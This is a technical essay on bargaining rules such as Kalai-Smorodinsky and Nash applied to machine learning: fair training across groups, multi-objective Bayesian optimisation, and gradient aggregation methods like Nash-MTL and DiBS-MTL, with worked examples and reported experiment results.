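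The best reply is that the axiom can rest on the arbitrariness of units instead. Examiners choose by convention whether to mark out of 100 or 500 and whether to subtract a correction for guessing, and a recommendation shouldn't depend on those choices. This argument needs no theory of gambles, and it seems sufficient to rule out the plain sum, the egalitarian rule and equal loss for benchmarks that have nothing in common except being percentages. It leaves open how to treat noisy benchmarks, but an analyst can drop those or give them a smaller exponent.

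The same reply supports more than affine invariance, because the choice between reporting a cost and reporting its logarithm is often a matter of convention too. Binois and colleagues note that taking the logarithm of an objective can move the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice along the set of Pareto-optimal options. Preventing this requires *ordinal invariance*, which means that the choice stays the same under any order-preserving transformation of each score. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result of Shapley that, for two players with infinitely many alternatives, only dictatorial rules and the rule that always selects disagreement are ordinally invariant. With finitely many alternatives, as on a list of models, many other ordinal rules exist, but they can use only the order of the scores on each benchmark, not the size of the differences.

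## Training one predictor to maximise its worst relative improvement

So far the options have been finished models. A bargaining rule can also serve as a training objective, in which case the options are all the predictors that training could produce. Han and colleagues use the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule this way to train one predictor for several groups of people.

### From risk to relative improvement

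The construction starts with a class of predictors $\mathcal{F}$, such as all straight-line formulas that predict income from age. A predictor's *risk* on group $g$, written $R_g(f)$, is its expected loss there, so lower is better. The baseline predictor $f_0$ ignores the inputs. In regression it predicts the overall mean for everyone. The ceiling comes from $f_g^*$, the predictor in the class with the lowest risk on group $g$ when no other group matters. With $b_g$ for the baseline's risk on group $g$ and $c_g$ for the risk of $f_g^*$ there, relative improvement is the share of the possible risk reduction that a predictor achieves:

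$$\rho_g(f)=\frac{b_g-R_g(f)}{b_g-c_g}$$

The training objective is to maximise $\min_g \rho_g(f)$ over $f \in \mathcal{F}$. For linear regression with squared loss, $\rho_g$ is the shared predictor's $R^2$ on group $g$ divided by the $R^2$ of that group's own best predictor, where $R^2$ is the share of the group's variance that a predictor explains.

An invented example shows how this differs from other training objectives. The input $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The outcome is $x$ plus noise of variance 1 in group 1, and $4x$ plus noise of variance 4 in group 2. The predictor multiplies $x$ by the same slope $\theta$ in both groups, so its risks are $1+(\theta-1)^2$ and $4+(\theta-4)^2$. The baseline is a slope of 0, which gives risks of 2 and 20. The lowest possible risks are 1 and 4, so group 1 can improve by at most 1 and group 2 by at most 16.

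| Training objective | Bargaining rule | Slope | Relative improvement, group 1 | Relative improvement, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst relative improvement | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Worst-group risk | Lowest raw score | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0.94 |
| Worst-group explained variance | Egalitarian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Worst-group regret | Equal loss | 2.50 | −1.25 | 0.86 |
| Product of risk reductions | Nash | 1.29 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

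The middle three objectives were in use before anyone described them as bargaining rules, and Han and colleagues matched each one to its rule. Minimising worst-group risk, known as group DRO, favours whichever group is noisier. Group 2's noise adds 4 to its risk at every slope, so group DRO moves the slope closer to group 2's best slope, even though no slope can remove the noise.

In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) make the same point with two data sources, one that always produces 0.1 and one that produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. The candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. Under squared loss, 0.3 has risks of 0.04 and 0.29, while 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst-case risk selects 0.6, which lowers the risk on the random source by 0.03 but raises it on the predictable source by 0.21. They therefore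 propose minimising the worst regret, which selects 0.3, where regret is the gap between a predictor's risk on a source and the lowest risk available on that source.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours worst-case risk over regret. Three predictors have risks of 0, 0.5 and just over 0.5 on one source, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Minimising the worst-case regret selects the second predictor, because its risk on the first source is slightly lower than the third's. Minimising the worst-case risk selects the third, which they call "arguably the right choice". If the baseline has a risk of 1 on both sources, maximising the worst relative improvement also selects the third, whose smaller value is just under 0.5, against 0.17 for the second.

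Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, proposed maximising the worst group's explained variance, which is the reduction in risk compared with a constant prediction. They proved that in linear regression the solution is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the groups' coefficients. In the invented example those averages run from 1 to 4, so the slope is 1. If the groups' slopes had opposite signs, the solution would be zero, which they treat as a warning that a single regression may mislead. They tested the method on minute-by-minute forecasts of the euro-dollar exchange rate, treating three consecutive time blocks as the groups. Ordinary least squares did well early in the training data and much worse on later data, while the new estimator performed more evenly.

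The baseline should not itself be a compromise among the groups. If it were the least-squares fit to all groups pooled together, any other predictor would do worse than the baseline for some group. The best worst-case gain would then be zero, and training would return the baseline.

Explained variance and regret both compare groups in raw units of loss, and in the example they err in opposite directions. With explained variance, the egalitarian rule gives group 1 all of its possible improvement, because that improvement is only 1. With regret, losing all of group 1's possible improvement counts no more than losing a sixteenth of group 2's. Agarwal and Zhang offer a version that divides each regret by a constant, but the constant reflects how far a data source lies from the training data, not how much improvement is possible there.

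### When a single predictor can match any mixture

The uniqueness theorems of bargaining theory assume that any mixture of two options is also available. A mixture of two predictors would mean tossing a coin to decide which one to use. Han and colleagues prove that the coin toss is unnecessary when the losses are convex, meaning that averaging two predictors never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses.

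In the example, slope 1 has risks (1, 13) and slope 4 has risks (10, 4). A fair coin between them gives (5.5, 8.5) on average. The single slope 2.5 gives (3.25, 6.25), which is better for both groups. The general proof takes the same step. Any mixture of predictors $f_1,\dots,f_k$ with weights $\lambda_i$ has risks $r_g=\sum_i\lambda_iR_g(f_i)$. If the averaged predictor $f=\sum_i\lambda_if_i$ belongs to the class, convexity gives

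$$R_g(f)\le r_g\quad\text{for every group }g.$$

So either a single predictor has the risks $r$, or $f$ is no worse for any group and better for at least one. Adding all mixtures to the set of achievable risks therefore adds no Pareto-optimal points, so a rule that selects a Pareto-optimal point from the enlarged set always selects one that a single predictor achieves. The theorem also requires the expected losses to be finite and the class to be convex and compact, which roughly means that the class contains its own averages and limits.

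If the loss is not convex, the averaged predictor can be worse than the mixture. Suppose the loss is 0 for a prediction within half a unit of the truth and 1 otherwise. The truth is always 1 in group 1 and always 4 in group 2, and everyone must get the same prediction. Predicting 1 has risks (0, 1), predicting 4 has risks (1, 0), and a coin toss between them has risks (½, ½). Predicting their average, 2.5, has risks (1, 1). With 2.5 as the baseline, the coin toss achieves half the possible improvement for each group, but any fixed prediction gives at least one group no improvement.

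This matters for benchmarks because most of them score answers as right or wrong. Even a convex loss on the predictions is not enough for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their predictions. Han and colleagues leave heavily overparameterised models as an open problem. For nonlinear models, they describe an iterative procedure that repeatedly raises the training weight of the group with the lowest relative improvement, and they report results consistent with their exact solutions.

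Some guarantees do not require convexity. In *Loss Gaps Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) train one model for several data holders and try to equalise the gaps between each holder's loss and that holder's lowest possible loss. They prove that their training procedure converges even when the losses are non-convex, but this does not establish that a single model can reach every Pareto-optimal compromise.

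### No group below the baseline, and the cost of estimation

If the baseline predictor belongs to the class, the trained predictor is at least as good as the baseline for every group. This is because the baseline has a relative improvement of 0 in every group, so the largest achievable minimum is at least 0. Minimax regret lacks this guarantee, and in the invented example it leaves group 1 well below the baseline. The same proof does give the guarantee for worst-group explained variance.

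The guarantee can fail if the baseline is outside the class of predictors, as when it is a deployed model that uses an input the new predictors lack. The guarantee still holds if some predictor in the class beats the baseline for every group.

All of this concerns true risks, which have to be estimated from data. Let $\hat f$ be the predictor that training selects from the sample and $f_{\mathrm{RI}}$ the one it would select with perfect knowledge. The error bound says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

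$$\min_g\rho_g(\hat f)\ \ge\ \min_g\rho_g(f_{\mathrm{RI}})-\frac{C}{\Delta}\max_g r_{n_g}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $r_{n_g}$ bounds the error in estimating risks from the $n_g$ observations in group $g$. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ under standard conditions and grows slowly as $\delta$ gets smaller. $\Delta$ is the smallest distance from baseline to ceiling in any group. An error of 0.01 in a risk becomes an error of about 0.1 in relative improvement when the distance is 0.1, and about 1, the whole scale, when the distance is 0.01. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the data needed for the same bound. Agarwal and Zhang's bounds have no $1/\Delta$ because regret involves no division. Ignoring units therefore requires more data, although the bound may overstate how much more, since it combines the smallest distance with the largest estimation error even when these belong to different groups.

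### The census experiment

Han and colleagues used the 2018 American Community Survey to check how often groups differ enough for this to matter. They predicted the logarithm of income for full-time workers in each of the 50 US states, using one input at a time (age, education, marital status or householder status). They divided workers either by sex or into white and non-white, which gave 400 configurations in total. For each configuration, they fitted linear models with 10,001 different weightings of the two groups to trace out the Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

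The ratio of the two groups' possible improvements had a median of 0.80 and ranged from 0.04 to 3.48 across configurations. It was near-symmetric, meaning between 0.8 and 1.25, in only 27% of cases, and more extreme than two to one in 26%. The imbalance was larger by race than by sex. With householder status as the input, the ratio by race was more extreme than two to one in 43 of the 50 states. With education as the input, the ratio by sex was near-symmetric in 33 states. The published ratios have no error bars, and some of their spread is probably sampling noise because the survey includes few non-white workers in small states.

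The next table shows what minimax regret did in three of the more lopsided cases.

| State, groups and input | Ratio of possible improvements | Relative improvement under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, race, age | 0.10 | White −74%, non-white 82% |
| North Dakota, sex, education | 0.33 | Men −28%, women 58% |
| Hawaii, race, age | 3.48 | White 78%, non-white 24% |

In the first case, maximising the worst relative improvement gives both groups 57% of their possible improvement. Relative improvement is the quantity this method optimises, so judging by it favours the method. If the white group's possible improvement is one unit, the non-white group's is about ten. Minimax regret leaves the groups 1.74 and 1.8 units short of their best, which is nearly equal, as intended. Maximising the worst relative improvement leaves them 0.43 and 4.3 units short. Anyone who thinks a unit of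 loss matters equally in both groups could reasonably prefer the minimax regret outcome, except that it makes predictions for white workers worse than guessing the mean. The choice depends on whether the units are comparable between groups, which income data cannot settle.

Using all four inputs together reduces the imbalance but does not eliminate it. The North Dakota ratio by race becomes 0.32, and California's is close to symmetric at 1.14.

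### From groups of people to metrics

Han and colleagues suggest replacing the groups with evaluation metrics, which leaves the algebra unchanged. Each $R_g$ can be any quantity we want to minimise, in its own unit, because the unit cancels in the ratio. For a benchmark scored out of 100, $R_g$ can be 100 minus the score. The no-harm guarantee also still holds, because its proof requires only that some available option be at least as good as the baseline on every metric.

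A list of finished language models is not a convex set, and "best predictor" also means something different for it. In the census experiment, $f_g^*$ is the best linear formula for one group, and its advantage over the mean measures how well age or education predicts income in that group. The counterpart for Maths would be the best model anyone could build for Maths alone with the same resources. Hardly anyone builds such models for comparison, so we have to use the best Maths score on the list instead.

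The conflict also has a different cause. The predictor must use one slope for both groups, and that slope cannot be both 1 and 4. A language model can distinguish a maths question from a quiz question, so its trade-offs come instead from limits on size, data and training effort. A later model may reach all of today's ceilings at once.

The moral argument for equal treatment is the hardest part to transfer to benchmarks. When the groups are made up of people, those people could object to worse predictions, and giving every group the same fraction of its possible improvement is one way to answer them. That reason doesn't apply to benchmarks, so the case for a balanced model has to rest on what its users need.

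### Tuning systems with many objectives

An earlier application of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule already treated metrics as the players. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) looked for good settings for systems that take perhaps half an hour per test. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to predict the results of untried settings and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Binois and colleagues assume that all objectives matter equally, and say that the rule is of no use otherwise.

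Their baseline is the *nadir*, the worst value each objective takes among the Pareto-optimal settings, and their ceiling is each objective's best value. They choose the Pareto-optimal setting that maximises the smallest relative improvement, which needs no theorem about mixtures.

The algorithm has to learn the baseline, the ceiling and the relevant part of the trade-off from few tests. After some initial tests, it repeats these steps:

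1. Fit a Gaussian process to each objective.
2. Simulate many versions of the objectives that agree with the results so far, and find the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice in each. The spread of these choices measures how uncertain the answer still is.
3. For each candidate setting, estimate how much a test there would reduce the spread.
4. Test the candidate with the largest expected reduction.

A second version replaces each value with its rank among the possible settings. The baseline is then the worst rank and the ceiling the best, so there is no nadir to estimate. Taking the logarithm of an objective doesn't change the ranks, so it doesn't change the choice. In a two-objective illustration with 5,000 settings, the rank-based choice was roughly the 1,200th best on both objectives. But ranks depend on which settings are compared, so sampling a setting evenly on a logarithmic scale instead of a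 linear one changes the ranks and can change the choice.

The algorithm came much closer to the known correct answer than simpler search strategies did on two artificial problems, one with four objectives and one with six. A standard method that tries to map the whole set of trade-offs did worse than random search on the four-objective problem, though it was not designed to find a central compromise. Optimising only two of the six objectives improved those two, but the other four worsened by more on average.

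The third problem was to tune six settings of a neural network that reads MNIST digits. The eight objectives were accuracy and cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) on each of three sets of data, plus training time and prediction time. The ordinary rule led to a faster but slightly less accurate network than the rank-based rule did. Most networks had errors close to the minimum, so a small loss of accuracy barely changed a network's value but lowered its rank by many places. The nadir was also so poor on every objective that almost any network looked good against it, and the search raised the smallest relative improvement by only about 1%.

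The last problem was to adjust 13 parameters so that a simulator of a building's occupants matched nine real-life figures, such as heating energy and hours of sleep. Of the 400 settings tested, 345 were Pareto-optimal within that set, so removing the others hardly narrowed the choice. In one version, Binois and colleagues replaced parts of the nadir with their own limits, such as an error of at most 30% or 50% on certain figures. This version gave the least uncertain estimates of relative improvement, while the version that estimated the whole nadir gave the most uncertain ones. The nadir may therefore be the hardest quantity to learn.

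They advise using the ordinary rule when the objectives are directly comparable as formulated, and ranks when the range of settings is well chosen. This is a notable restriction, because the ordinary rule's appeal is that it ignores units. Affine invariance handles differences in units, such as seconds and percentages, but not an objective whose values cluster near one end of its scale.

In their 2021 chapter, Binois and colleagues applied the rule to an electrical filter with five objectives, and tried two baselines. The first was the nadir. The second came from a game that assigns some of the design variables to each objective, and was the point where no objective can be improved by changing only its own variables. The baselines led to different designs. Binois and colleagues suggest the first design if the ranges of the objectives matter to the engineer, and the second if the division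 of the variables matters more.

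## Bargaining between gradients during training

Han and colleagues apply a bargaining rule once, to the finished predictor, whereas most work on bargaining in deep learning applies one at every step of training. In that work, the players are tasks that share one neural network, such as labelling the objects in a photo and estimating how far away they are. They bargain over a small change to the network's parameters.

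The gradient of task $i$, written $g_i$, lists how fast that task's loss rises as each parameter increases. Changing the parameters by a small step $-\eta v$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\, g_i\cdot v$, which is positive when $g_i$ and $v$ point broadly the same way. The usual method adds up the losses, which makes $v$ the sum of the gradients. This can fail when gradients point in opposing directions, because a step that helps one task then hurts another. It can also fail when one gradient is so much longer than the others that it alone determines the direction of the step. This is the same problem as the Maths paper out of 500, since multiplying a loss by five makes its gradient five times as long.

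### The bargain over a single step

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treated the choice of $v$ as Nash's bargaining problem and called the resulting method Nash-MTL. Task $i$'s utility is $g_i\cdot v$. The baseline leaves the parameters unchanged, which gives every task a utility of 0. The possible agreements are all vectors $v$ with length at most $\epsilon$, a small radius. This set is convex and the utilities are linear in $v$, so the mixtures that Nash's theorem needs are always available.

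The Nash rule maximises the product of the utilities, or equivalently $\sum_i \log(g_i\cdot v)$. The solution takes four steps:

1. Lengthening $v$ raises every utility, so the best $v$ lies on the surface of the ball.
2. At the best point on the surface, no sideways movement can raise the objective. The objective's own gradient must therefore point along $v$, which gives $\sum_i g_i/(g_i\cdot v)=\lambda v$ for some positive $\lambda$.
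3. So $v$ is a weighted sum of the task gradients, $v=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i$, with $\alpha_i=1/(\lambda\, g_i\cdot v)$. Only the direction matters, so $\lambda$ can be 1, and then $g_i\cdot v=1/\alpha_i$.
4. If $G$ is the matrix whose columns are the gradients, then $v=G\alpha$, and the conditions for all tasks together are

$$G^\top G\,\alpha = 1/\alpha,$$

where $1/\alpha$ means the reciprocal of each weight.

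$G^\top G$ is the Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of gradients. For a single task the condition reads

$$\alpha_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j\, g_j\cdot g_i=\frac{1}{\alpha_i}.$$

If the other tasks' gradients also reduce task $i$'s loss, the sum is positive and the weight $\alpha_i$ is smaller. If they increase that loss, $\alpha_i$ is larger to compensate.

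For example, suppose two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 10 and 1. The sum over other tasks is zero, so $100\,\alpha_1=1/\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_1=0.1$, while $\alpha_2=1$. The Nash update moves one unit along each gradient, whereas the plain sum moves ten units along the first for every unit along the second. The next table compares steps of length 1 and includes the egalitarian rule, which an older method called MGDA applies to each step.

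| Rule for the step | Movement along gradient 1 | Movement along gradient 2 | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.995 | 0.100 | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| Nash | 0.707 | 0.707 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Egalitarian (MGDA) | 0.100 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A step of length 1 can lower a task's loss by at most the length of its gradient, so the two movement columns also show each task's improvement as a fraction of the largest possible. The plain sum gives the second task a tenth of its largest possible improvement, and MGDA gives the first task the same fraction.

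For any two tasks, the Nash update points along the sum of their gradients after each is scaled to length 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same direction. Once both gradients have length 1, swapping the tasks leaves the problem unchanged, so Pareto optimality, symmetry and affine invariance are enough to determine the direction. The disputed independence axiom is needed only when there are three or more tasks.

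Suppose tasks 1 and 2 have the same gradient of length 1, and task 3 has a gradient of the same length at right angles to it. Adding the three gradients moves 2 units in the shared direction for each unit in task 3's direction. The Nash solution moves 1.41 units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves 1. IMTL-G, a method from 2021, also aims for a direction that gives all tasks the same relative improvement. Navon and colleagues object that it can produce a step that is not Pareto-optimal. The straight line from baseline to ideal point has the same weakness with three or more objectives.

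### Computing the weights

With more than two tasks, finding the weights usually requires a numerical solver. Navon and colleagues rewrite each condition as $\log\alpha_i+\log(g_i\cdot G\alpha)=0$. They then minimise $\sum_i g_i\cdot G\alpha$ while keeping every left-hand side at zero or above. This problem is convex, and its solution often satisfies the conditions exactly. They refine it with up to 20 further rounds of approximation, though this had little effect on the trained networks.

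The greater slowdown comes from computing a separate gradient for each task, which requires a separate backward pass through the network. In a robotics test with ten tasks, training took 40.7 seconds per episode with Nash-MTL and 7.3 seconds with a plain shared model. Recomputing the weights only once every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds, and the success rate fell from 91% to 87%.

*Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (Zhao, 2026) shows that investors already solve the same equation when they build risk-budgeting portfolios, which give each asset a prescribed share of the portfolio's variance. If the Gram matrix $Q=G^\top G$ replaces the covariance matrix, equal shares give the Nash weights. Two uncorrelated assets with volatilities of 10% and 1% get holdings in the ratio 1 to 10, just as the gradients of lengths 10 and 1 got weights of 0.1 and 1.

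The weights minimise $\tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha-\sum_i\log\alpha_i$. Zhao proved that this minimum exists, and is unique, exactly when some small step improves every task. The result covers duplicated tasks, as in the three-task example, which Navon and colleagues had excluded by assuming linearly independent gradients. It also leads to a simple solver. With the other weights held fixed, task $i$'s condition is a quadratic equation with one positive root,

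$$\alpha_i=\frac{-r_i+\sqrt{r_i^2+4Q_{ii}}}{2Q_{ii}},\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\ne i}Q_{ij}\alpha_j,$$

and the solver cycles through the tasks until every product $\alpha_i(Q\alpha)_i$ is close enough to 1. The tolerance can be loose. Any fixed relative error below 100% still guarantees that a short enough step lowers every task's loss, although looser tolerances require shorter steps. Zhao, who credits the proof strategy to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Ultra, reports no training experiments, and points out that a faster solver saves little time if computing the gradients is most of the work.

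### The 2022 experiments

Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on three sets of prediction tasks. In QM9, the network predicts 11 properties of small molecules. In NYUv2, it predicts object labels, depth and surface orientation in indoor photos, and in Cityscapes, it predicts object labels and depth in street scenes. The table shows how much worse the shared network did than separate networks trained for each task, as a percentage averaged over the measures. A negative number means the shared network did better on average.

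| Benchmark | Plain sum of losses | Sum of the logarithms of the losses | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 177.6 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| NYUv2 | 5.6 | 4.4 | −4.0 |
| Cityscapes | 22.6 | 14.1 | 6.8 |

Nash-MTL had the lowest figure of any method on QM9 and NYUv2. On Cityscapes it came second, behind the 5.9 scored by a method that weights tasks by estimated uncertainty. In the robotics test, MT10, a simulated arm performs ten tasks, including pressing buttons and opening windows. Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for the plain shared model and 90% for ten separately trained models.

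Adding the logarithms of the losses (middle column) removes the effect of their units, as Nash-MTL does, but doesn't account for how the gradients interact. This change alone closes 86% of the gap between the plain sum and Nash-MTL on QM9, but only an eighth of it on NYUv2. Removing the effect of units therefore seems to have provided most of the benefit when the losses differed greatly in scale, and much less of it elsewhere.

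The percentage average also combines scores that share no unit, and on QM9 it depends heavily on one property. In a later rerun of the plain sum, the shared network's error on that property was 5.13, about ten times the separate network's 0.50. That property contributed half of the average across 11 properties.

### Unequal power, and experts as players

Equal treatment makes little sense when only one task matters. Engineers with few labelled examples often add auxiliary tasks whose only purpose is to improve the main one. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, drop the symmetry axiom and use the weighted Nash product, with a bargaining power $p_i$ for each task. The condition becomes

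$$G^\top G\,\alpha=p/\alpha.$$

When the gradients are at right angles, the update moves $\sqrt{p_i}$ units in each task's direction, so a task with four times the bargaining power gets twice the movement.

Their method, AuxiNash, learns the bargaining powers during training. It estimates how a small change in each power would affect the trained parameters, and through them the main task's loss on unseen data, then adjusts the powers to reduce that loss. In a small regression problem with one helpful and one harmful auxiliary task, it learned to disregard the harmful one. Learning the powers replaces a search over weights that grows exponentially with the number of tasks. It also removes the problem of objectives that share no scale, because every weight is judged by its effect on the main task's loss. Someone comparing finished models on several benchmarks usually has no main benchmark to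 use in this way.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, use the same equation, but the players are the experts in a mixture-of-experts network instead of tasks. Such a network has layers made up of several subnetworks, called experts, and normally sends each input through only a few of them. Merging instead combines the experts' parameters into one subnetwork. Each expert's utility is the inner product between the update to a shared base expert and the difference between the expert's parameters and the base's. That difference takes the place of a gradient.

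On WikiText-103, a test of predicting text, a small model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 83.2 with the bargaining weights and 85.0 with a similar method that averages the experts. For a medium-sized model, the bargaining weights lowered perplexity from 36.6 to 36.2, but an ordinary mixture that used two experts per input scored 35.6. Nguyen and colleagues' method beat that mixture, at 35.4, only after they added a form of momentum. On DeepSeek-MoE, which has 16 billion parameters, most gains over averaging were between 0.05 and 0.2 percentage points. Using plain averaging as the disagreement point, instead of no update, changed the results by about 0.04 points at most.

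A high utility here means only that the update points towards an expert's parameters, not that the network performs better on anything. The last result is therefore weak evidence that baselines hardly matter for scores, and the experiments test a useful formula more than a bargain between objectives.

### From fair steps to a fair result

The theory guarantees only that step-by-step bargaining approaches a *Pareto-stationary* point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero and so no small step improves every task. Navon and colleagues proved this for their method, but only for linearly independent gradients and without a convergence rate. In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (May 2026), Hu, Ho and Yu removed the independence assumption and proved a rate for a wide class of methods.

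Their argument is short. Suppose the step direction $d$ is a weighted average of the gradients, $d=\sum_k\lambda_k g_k$, and makes no task worse, so that every $d\cdot g_k$ is at least 0. No weight exceeds 1, so

$$d\cdot\sum_k g_k\ \ge\ \sum_k\lambda_k\,d\cdot g_k=\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

A step along $-d$ therefore lowers the sum of the losses by at least a fixed multiple of $\lVert d\rVert^2$. The losses are bounded below, so after $T$ steps the smallest $\lVert d\rVert$ so far shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The distance from Pareto stationarity is at most $\lVert d\rVert$, so its smallest value so far shrinks at least as fast.

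Hu and colleagues also group the methods into a family in which each method chooses its steps by a power mean of the tasks' gains. The ordinary average gives the plain sum, the geometric mean gives Nash-MTL, and the smallest gain gives MGDA. Sobel's family uses the same formula, but applies it to relative improvements instead of raw gains. The convergence result still holds if training switches at random between suitable methods from one step to the next, so convergence is no evidence that the Nash weights, or those of any other member, are the right ones.

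A Pareto-optimal step also does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal result. Hu and colleagues trained networks to predict income while reducing two measures of unfairness. Nash-MTL, with its weights scaled to sum to 1, reached 76.2% accuracy with fairness gaps of 59.0 and 7.1 points. DualProj, which starts from the average gradient and removes any part that would harm a task, did better on all three measures, with 79.0% accuracy and gaps of 54.0 and 6.2 points. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment to check their theory, not to rank methods.

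Even when training reaches a Pareto-optimal point, it may not be the one that a bargain over final losses would select. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the losses are the squared distances from the points $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The Nash step bisects the angle between the directions to the two points, so with small steps both distances shrink at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts at distances 2 and 3 therefore ends at distances 0.5 and 1.5.

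| Procedure | Final distances | Final losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargain at each step | 0.50, 1.50 | 0.25, 2.25 |
| Nash bargain over final losses | 0.66, 1.34 | 0.44, 1.79 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain over final losses | 0.80, 1.20 | 0.64, 1.44 |

The last two rows use the starting losses, 4 and 9, as the baseline. If the losses had been the distances themselves, training would have followed the same path, and its endpoint would have been exactly the Nash bargain over final losses. So whether the endpoint counts as a Nash bargain depends on how the losses are written, even though this doesn't affect training. The endpoint also depends on where training starts. If the starting distances had been 3 and 2, the second task would have ended with the smaller loss.

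Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, use these two losses for a starker case. At the point $(0,0.9)$ the gradients are exactly opposed, so no step helps both tasks. They make the point about IMTL-G, but Nash-MTL would stop there too, with losses of 0.01 and 3.61. The Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS), which dates from 2025, keeps going. It repeats

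$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\sum_i \lVert x-x_i^*\rVert\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert},$$

where $x_i^*$ is the point at which task $i$'s own loss is lowest and $\alpha$ is now a step size. Each task's influence grows with the distance from its own minimum. At $(0,0.9)$ those distances are 0.1 and 1.9, so the point moves towards $(0,0)$, where both losses are 1. Some steps make the first task worse, which Nash-MTL never does on purpose.

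DiBS uses only the directions of the gradients and the locations of the minima. A monotone transformation of a loss changes neither, so it doesn't affect the result. Because the minima of a large network's losses are unknown, DiBS-MTL, the version for neural networks, replaces each minimum with the farthest point that a small step against that task's gradient could reach. All the distances are then equal at the start of each update, and the one-step version scales each gradient to length 1 and adds them. The scaled gradients cancel at $(0,0.9)$, so DiBS-MTL stops there as well.

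Murthy and colleagues contrast their method with the Nash solution, which they describe as invariant only to affine changes. That is right for a bargain over final losses, but Nash-MTL, if computed exactly, is also invariant to replacing a loss $\ell$ with $h(\ell)$, for any smooth function $h$ with positive slope. This replacement multiplies the gradient at each point by the positive number $h'(\ell)$, and Zhao's analysis confirms that multiplying any gradient by a positive number leaves the Nash direction unchanged.

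Murthy and colleagues re-expressed the reward for one of the ten MT10 tasks at a time, for instance by raising it to the fourth power while keeping its sign. They did this for three tasks, and each time training with Nash-MTL became so unstable that the simulator failed. DiBS-MTL had success rates of 85%, 92% and 70% in the three cases, and the plain sum had 48%, 20% and 23%. The chain-rule argument does not cover these cases, because it applies to re-expressed losses, and this kind of reinforcement learning first fits a model to the rewards. The experiment shows a practical weakness in Nash-MTL, though probably one of numerical stability more than of the bargaining rule. With the original rewards, Nash-MTL did better than DiBS-MTL, at 97% against 89%.

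### Gradient length as information

The invariance itself is a plausible cause of the stability problem. Gradients normally shrink as training approaches a solution, which makes the steps smaller. The Nash update always has length $\sqrt m$ for $m$ tasks, even when the tasks can gain little more together. If two gradients of length 1 are 170 degrees apart, their average has length 0.09, but the Nash update has length 1.41. Hu and colleagues left the unscaled version of Nash-MTL out of their income experiment because it was unstable, and found that making the weights sum to 1 smoothed training considerably.

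Gradient length can also indicate how much there is to gain. A task that the model has nearly finished learning has a short gradient, and when training estimates gradients from small samples of data, much of that gradient may be noise. Scaling it up gives the noise as much influence as the gradient of a task with plenty left to learn. If the losses do share a unit, a longer gradient means a larger improvement in that unit, and there is no reason to ignore it.

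Navon and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They call affine invariance the only one of Nash's four axioms that is not natural for multi-task training, but argue that without it a single direction can easily dominate. The 2023 paper on auxiliary tasks repeats that Nash's solution suits this setting even though it ignores gradient lengths. Navon and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from QM9, where the losses differ most in scale, but the result did not hold up when Murthy and colleagues reran the experiment. The table uses the same percentage measure as before.

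| Benchmark | Plain sum, 2022 | Plain sum, 2026 | Nash-MTL, 2022 | Nash-MTL, 2026 | One-step DiBS-MTL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 177.6 | 167.2 | 62.0 | 165.1 | 71.8 |
| NYUv2 | 5.6 | 3.1 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.1 |
| Cityscapes | 22.6 | 87.6 | 6.8 | 25.3 | 29.1 |

The QM9 rerun looks suspicious because Nash-MTL's error was within 3% of the plain sum's on all 11 properties, which would be a strange coincidence for a method that ignores gradient length. One-step DiBS-MTL also ignores gradient length and scored 71.8, so a fault in the rerun seems more likely than a failure of Nash-MTL. Cityscapes has only two tasks, so Nash-MTL and one-step DiBS-MTL move in the same direction from the same parameters. The gap of about four points between them must come from step length, solver error or chance, and gaps of that size between other methods may not be meaningful either.

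These comparisons don't show whether bargaining beats a weighted sum with well-chosen weights, because the plain sum in both papers gives every task a weight of 1. Two papers from 2022, by Kurin and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues, argue for such sums. Murthy and colleagues cite both and reply that in practice a sum can leave some tasks undertrained, and that it cannot always reach every Pareto-optimal point. If the losses are convex, though, any Pareto-stationary point also minimises some fixed weighted sum, so Nash-MTL can at most remove the need to search for the weights.

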